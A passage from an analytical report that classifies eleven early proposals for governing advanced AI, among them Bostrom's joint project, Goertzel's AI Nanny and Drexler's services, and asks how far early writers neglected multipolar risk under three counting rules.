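None of these critics claims that multipolar risk went unnoticed. Critch and Krueger credit Bostrom's book and the race model by Armstrong and colleagues with showing that competition makes developers careless. In his 2021 story, Critch lists that model among earlier successes, along with Dafoe's agenda, the article on structural risk and the blogger Scott Alexander's idea of an "ascended economy" of companies that no longer need people. The critics complain that there was too little work of this kind and that most of it offered no solutions.

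### Eleven proposals

The table covers the eleven early plans that are specific enough to classify. It includes Drexler's report, although that came out in January 2019. It leaves out Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's paper and Dafoe's agenda, which recommend no particular arrangement, and Dewey's chapter, which compares several strategies.

A plan passes the test in the fourth column if it would not lead to a singleton in the narrow sense. The table leaves out the questions about exclusion and values, which rarely affect the result. The last column shows whether the plan does anything to keep several powers safe from each other once very advanced AI exists.

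| Proposal | Who may build? | Who controls the result, and for how long? | Does it leave several independent powers? | Does it help keep them safe afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's common good principle | Anyone | Whoever builds it, with no end date | It allows one or many | No |
| Bostrom's joint project | One main project | The members, with no end date | If progress is slow or the members take copies home | No |
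| Shulman and Armstrong's agreement | Possibly several states | The participating powers, or whoever gets early AI, with no fixed term | If ordinary inspection works | No |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | One | The nanny, for up to 200 years at a time | No | No |
| Marcus's CERN for AI | Anyone | Anyone who uses the published results | Yes | No |
| Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's treaty | Several states, within limits | Depends on the enforcement, with no fixed term | If the enforcer cannot overrule them all | Partly |
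| OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause | Anyone, until a project qualifies for help | The project that gets the help, with no time limit | If some leading developers don't adopt it | No |
| Tomasik's compromise | Anyone | The parties, or one AI that serves them all, while the deal holds | If the parties don't hand over to one AI | Partly |
| Bostrom's partial openness | Several developers | Each developer, with no fixed term | At first, but perhaps not after superintelligence | No |
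| Erdélyi and Goldsmith's organization | Anyone | Developers, under national and international rules | Yes | No |
| Drexler's services | Many | Many owners and users, with no fixed term | Yes | Yes |

### If any work on coordination counts

The broadest rule counts every plan meant to get rival developers or states to cooperate. All eleven plans meet it, including the AI Nanny, which governments might have installed together.

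Ten might be a fairer figure, since Marcus was not trying to protect anyone from a race. Either number is enough to refute the claims that nobody noticed the dangers of rivalry and that nobody tried to avoid them.

This rule can't show whether anyone worked on making a lasting multipolar world safe, because it counts a machine that rules everyone the same as a treaty among equals. Similarly, a count of all medical research wouldn't distinguish a cure for a disease from advice for living with it, which patients need if they can't get the cure.

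### If the plan has to leave several powers

Under a stricter rule, a plan counts only if independent powers remain. Marcus's laboratory, Erdélyi and Goldsmith's regulator, and Drexler's services clearly pass, while the AI Nanny clearly fails. The other seven plans could pass or fail, so between three and ten count.

Most of that range comes from things the proposers could not have known, such as how fast AI would improve and how many laboratories would copy OpenAI's promise. A critic who expects a sudden jump in ability will therefore count far fewer plans than one who expects gradual progress, even if they interpret the texts the same way.

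The three clear passes are also less impressive than they look. Marcus's plan and Erdélyi and Goldsmith's leave the world's powers in place mainly because they deal with ordinary AI, which would not have let anyone rule the world. Among those who considered far more powerful systems, only Drexler clearly made a lasting division of power part of the plan.

Under this rule, some people still count as having worked on arrangements with many powers, so the charge that nobody did is false. But most people who thought about superintelligence either left the number of powers open or were willing to see it fall to one, so a milder charge holds up.

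The critics' own remedies show how strict the rule is. Critch and Krueger suggest designing AI so that several companies or governments can control a single system together, since developers who expect a share of the control have less reason to race for it. They add that each party would want to protect its own survival, so two parties sharing control would both argue for safety. But if all the leading rivals shared one dominant system, they would have something very like Bostrom's joint project. Under the rule, this proposal might therefore not count as attention to a multipolar world, even though it came from two of the people who did most to press the charge of neglect.

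### If the plan has to make that world safe

The strictest rule counts only work on keeping several powers safe from each other after the transition to very advanced AI. Drexler's work qualifies, because he explained how strong defences and a shared gain in wealth might keep the peace. Tomasik's partly qualifies, because he looked for ways for factions to keep each other in check but would also have accepted a single AI that served everyone. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy deserve some credit for their concern with stability.

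One plan qualifies, or three if the criteria are applied generously. Bostrom's paper on openness does not qualify, even though it analyses multipolar dangers in more detail than most of the others, because his main long-run hope was global coordination strong enough to end the multipolar condition. The common good principle does not qualify because it does nothing to stop superintelligent powers from fighting.

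Counting whole plans misses some smaller ideas. These include Goertzel and Pitt's suggestion of a network of AIs that police each other, and Shulman's idea of an AI inspector that can report only treaty violations. The AI Nanny is not among them. Other writers describe these two ideas in a few sentences each, and neither amounts to a research programme.

By this rule, "nobody" is slightly too strong and "very few" is accurate. Counting only work published before 2019 would also exclude Drexler's report, which would make the charge even stronger.

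### Does trying to escape a danger count as working on it?

Defenders of the early writers can say that the strictest rule is unfair, because someone who wants to unite rival powers because their rivalry might kill everyone has plainly thought about rivalry. They can also argue that if a multipolar world is a trap, looking for a way out is more useful than making life in it more comfortable.

Aiming at a singleton may not excuse neglecting multipolar risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the world forms a singleton, that a singleton is certain to turn out well, and that a multipolar world has a 20% chance of doing so. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 44%. Raising the chance of a singleton by ten percentage points increases this to 52%. Raising a multipolar world's chance of turning out well by the same amount instead increases it to 51%, which is almost as good.

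But Bostrom thought that singletons could be bad. If a singleton has only a 60% chance of turning out well, the overall chance of a good outcome starts at 32%. Making a singleton ten points more likely raises that to 36%, while adding ten points to the chance that a multipolar world turns out well raises it to 39%. Working only on escaping a multipolar world is best for someone who is confident that a singleton would be good, or who thinks that nothing can make a multipolar world much safer. The second belief is reasonable if a single defector can destroy everyone and nobody can stop it, because preparing for a world with many powers might then only delay disaster. *The Polarity Problem*, however, holds that multipolar scenarios tend to be safer than those with one dominant power. If that is right, escaping a multipolar world would make things worse.

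Critch and Krueger did not claim to know whether people would manage a world of many AIs without special preparation. They mention the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which states signed in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. They contrast it with the First World War, when generals had machine guns and poison gas but had not learned how those weapons changed war. They argue for starting early because the research needed to prepare would be hard to do once the world has become unstable. Their argument holds even if a multipolar world is unlikely, as long as it is likely enough to be worth preparing for.

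A defender has a better reply if the arrangement is temporary. Rival states might build one AI together, use it to get through the most dangerous years, and then become separate powers again. Such a plan would allow a multipolar world later, and it might be the best way to reach one safely. None of the early plans was like this, though, since even Goertzel's temporary nanny would not have handed power back to governments. The members of a project that did dissolve would also need to agree beforehand on rules for any copies of the system they took home.

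Work meant for the period before superintelligence can remain useful after it. States that learn to check whether their rivals have paused could use the same inspectors to check that nobody is getting too far ahead. Trust between governments also carries over. Work on avoiding a dangerous race therefore overlaps with work on making a lasting balance safe, and under the strictest rule, people like Shulman and Armstrong, who worked on verification, get too little credit. But some methods would stop working. A human inspector who can follow a laboratory's work today might be useless once AI systems do the research themselves.

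### Research on one AI can help a world of many

Another defence is that the technical research was never really about a single dominant AI. In a reply to *Utopia in the Fog*, a commenter who broadly supported work on making AI do what people intend said he did not consider a single superintelligence likely. He thought most people in the field expected a world full of superintelligent systems. He saw the research as urgent because of competition, and thought that without competition people could take their time.

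He did think that the number of powers changes what counts as success. With many rivals, a safe AI has to be nearly as capable as the unsafe ones, unless new institutions protect the people who use it. So research on one AI and one owner helps a multipolar world much more if it makes AI safe with little loss of capability than if the loss remains large.

This is a good answer to the claim that all such work assumed a singleton, but it doesn't address the ambulance problem, because both cars in that experiment behaved as they were trained to. Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), considered work on one person and one AI a useful first step, but inadequate for preventing extinction. He pointed out that to be even 55% sure that a million AI operations all avoid a disaster, people have to be about 99.99994% sure of each one.

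Research that involves many AIs doesn't necessarily help a multipolar world. Critch rated multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems by letting them interact, 2 out of 10 for preventing extinction. He expected companies to use it mostly to run fleets of fast machines, and he feared that machines good at cooperating with each other might leave people out. He gave 7 out of 10 to computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, although he classed it as work on a single AI.

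### What eleven texts cannot measure

This report includes the eleven proposals because they are about cooperation, so naturally they all pay attention to it. By contrast, at most one in five technical research agendas deals with several parties. Both counts can be right, because philosophers and policy researchers were thinking about rivalry while many engineers were not. Critch and Krueger's complaint was mainly about the engineers.

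The count also gives every text equal weight, although Bostrom's joint project takes up part of a chapter in a widely read book and the merge-and-assist clause is a couple of sentences in a company's charter. Three of the eleven rows are Bostrom's. The table doesn't show how many people worked on an idea, how much money they had or whether any developer changed its plans as a result. A well-funded institute working on treaties between AI powers would have added only one row, even though it would have mattered more than several additional essays.

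The closest thing to a measure of effort in these sources is a set of scores that Critch gave to research areas, where 10 means the most neglected. He called the scores "entirely subjective", and they concern technical progress, so an area that people discuss a lot can still score high. His four areas involving one person and one AI average 6 for 2015, and his three involving several people average 7.3. By 2020 the averages had fallen to 4 and 5. He therefore judged work involving several people to be somewhat more neglected in both years. His highest score for 2015, a 9, went to the basic theory of what an agent is, which he did not class as work on many people or many AIs.

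The charge of neglect also needs a point of comparison. In 2015 very few people worked on any part of the problem, and a field with a few dozen researchers might sensibly start by studying one AI before moving on to thousands. Whether they focused on one AI for too long depends on how soon powerful AI would arrive and whether one developer would be far ahead. The early writers disagreed about both.

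Finally, a plan that doesn't mention the end state is poor evidence of what its author wanted. OpenAI's charter does not describe the world after another project succeeds with OpenAI's help. Its drafters may have expected one dominant project, expected several to survive, or put off the question because AGI seemed far away. Only the last would be neglect, and the charter's wording is consistent with all three.
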